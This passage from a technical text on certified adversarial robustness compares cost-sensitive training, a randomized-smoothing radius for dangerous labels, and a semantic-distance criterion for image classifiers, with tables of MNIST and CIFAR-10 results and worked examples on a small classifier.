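Most of the benefit in their experiments came from adding a penalty to the training loss for each costly label change they couldn't rule out. They compared the resulting network with one trained against all label changes equally. The table shows the share of relevant test images for which the proof failed, at an l∞ radius of 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

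| Costly change | Equal training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 to any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| any odd digit to any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| cat to plane | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| any animal to any vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

Gains were generally larger when fewer changes had a cost. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10.

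Costs can also vary by label change. In a test inspired by cheque forgery, only changes from a smaller digit to a larger one had a cost, equal to the square of the difference. Turning a 1 into a 9 cost 64, and turning it into a 2 cost 1. The average cost per image fell from 2.245 to 0.947. This average overstates the expected damage because it adds up the costs of all the changes that the proof can't rule out, and an attacker can make only one at a time.

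Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their proofs work only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, carry the idea over to Gaussian noise, which also works with large ones. Their radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_D)),

where p_A is the probability of the top label and p_D is that of the most probable label with a cost. This is the formula of Cohen and colleagues with the most likely dangerous label in place of the runner-up. If the prediction is correct, the new radius is therefore never smaller than the old one. For the small classifier at the origin with σ = 2, it rises from 2.86 to 3.37 when only b has a cost.

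Both methods look up the costs by the true label, which a deployed system doesn't know. The predicted label can partly replace it. Suppose a system predicts "benign" for a scan and can prove that no input within ε of it would be labeled "malignant". If an attacker changed the scan by at most ε, the original wouldn't have been labeled "malignant" either. This rules out an attack of that size having hidden a correct diagnosis of "malignant", but the classifier could still have misclassified the original scan.

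### Semantic distance

Qin and colleagues assign a distance d(i, j) to each pair of labels, for example from their positions in a hierarchy, and limit the average distance from the true label i:

Σⱼ d(i, j) · P(j | x′) ≤ τ  for every x′ in the ball,

where P(j | x′) is the probability that the network gives to label j, and τ is a threshold that the user chooses. A large probability for a nearby label can then count as much as a small probability for a distant one.

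This condition isn't linear in the logits, so ordinary verifiers can't check it directly. Multiplying both sides by the sum of the exponentials in the softmax turns it into

Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x′)) · (d(i, j) − τ) ≤ 0.

The verifier bounds each exponential from below by its own curve and from above by a straight line, much as linear bounds enclose a ReLU, and solves the resulting convex problem. The method is sound but incomplete.

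For the small classifier, let t be the correct label, at a distance of 1 from a and 5 from b, and let τ be 1. The formula becomes −1 + 0 · exp(a) + 4 · exp(b) ≤ 0. The coefficient for a is zero, so the network may switch completely from t to a. The logit of b must stay below −ln 4, or about −1.39, which holds up to an l2 distance of 2.61 from the origin. The criterion fails well before the distance of 4 at which b can first win.

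With many classes, the condition can also hold when a distant label ranks first. It limits the probability of label j to τ/d(i, j), which is 20% for b in this example, but among 100 classes a label can rank first with a probability just over 1%. To be sure of excluding a label, the user must set τ no higher than the label's distance divided by the number of classes. Whether the condition holds also depends on the network's confidence, since rescaling the logits changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

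### What each criterion asks of the user

The table gives the l2 radius of each criterion for the small classifier, where t is the correct label, a is a harmless alternative and b is a dangerous one.

| Criterion | The user supplies | Needs the true label | At (0, 0) | At (−2.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | nothing | no | 3 | 0.5 |
| RT2 | K = 2 | no | 3 | 2.47 |
| Affinity sets {t, a} and {b} | groups of labels | no | 3 | 2.47 |
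| Prediction stays in {t, a} | a list for each image | no | 4 | 4 |
| Only t to b has a cost | a cost for each pair | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Average distance at most 1 | a distance for each pair, and τ | yes | 2.61 | 2.61 |

Affinity robustness holds over a smaller radius than the rule that the prediction must stay in {t, a}, because it also requires a set of labels to stay the same. But it lets the classifier show the user that set.

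The cost and distance criteria need much more information. ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of different labels, too many to assign costs to one by one. A class hierarchy can fill in the values automatically, but it groups labels by kind rather than by the harm of confusing them, so an edible mushroom and a poisonous one may be close together. For a system with a few dangerous labels, it is more practical to assign costs only to changes that involve those labels and set the rest to zero. This guarantees nothing about other changes, including any dangerous ones the user forgot to list. Ordinary invariance avoids this gap because it rules out every label change.
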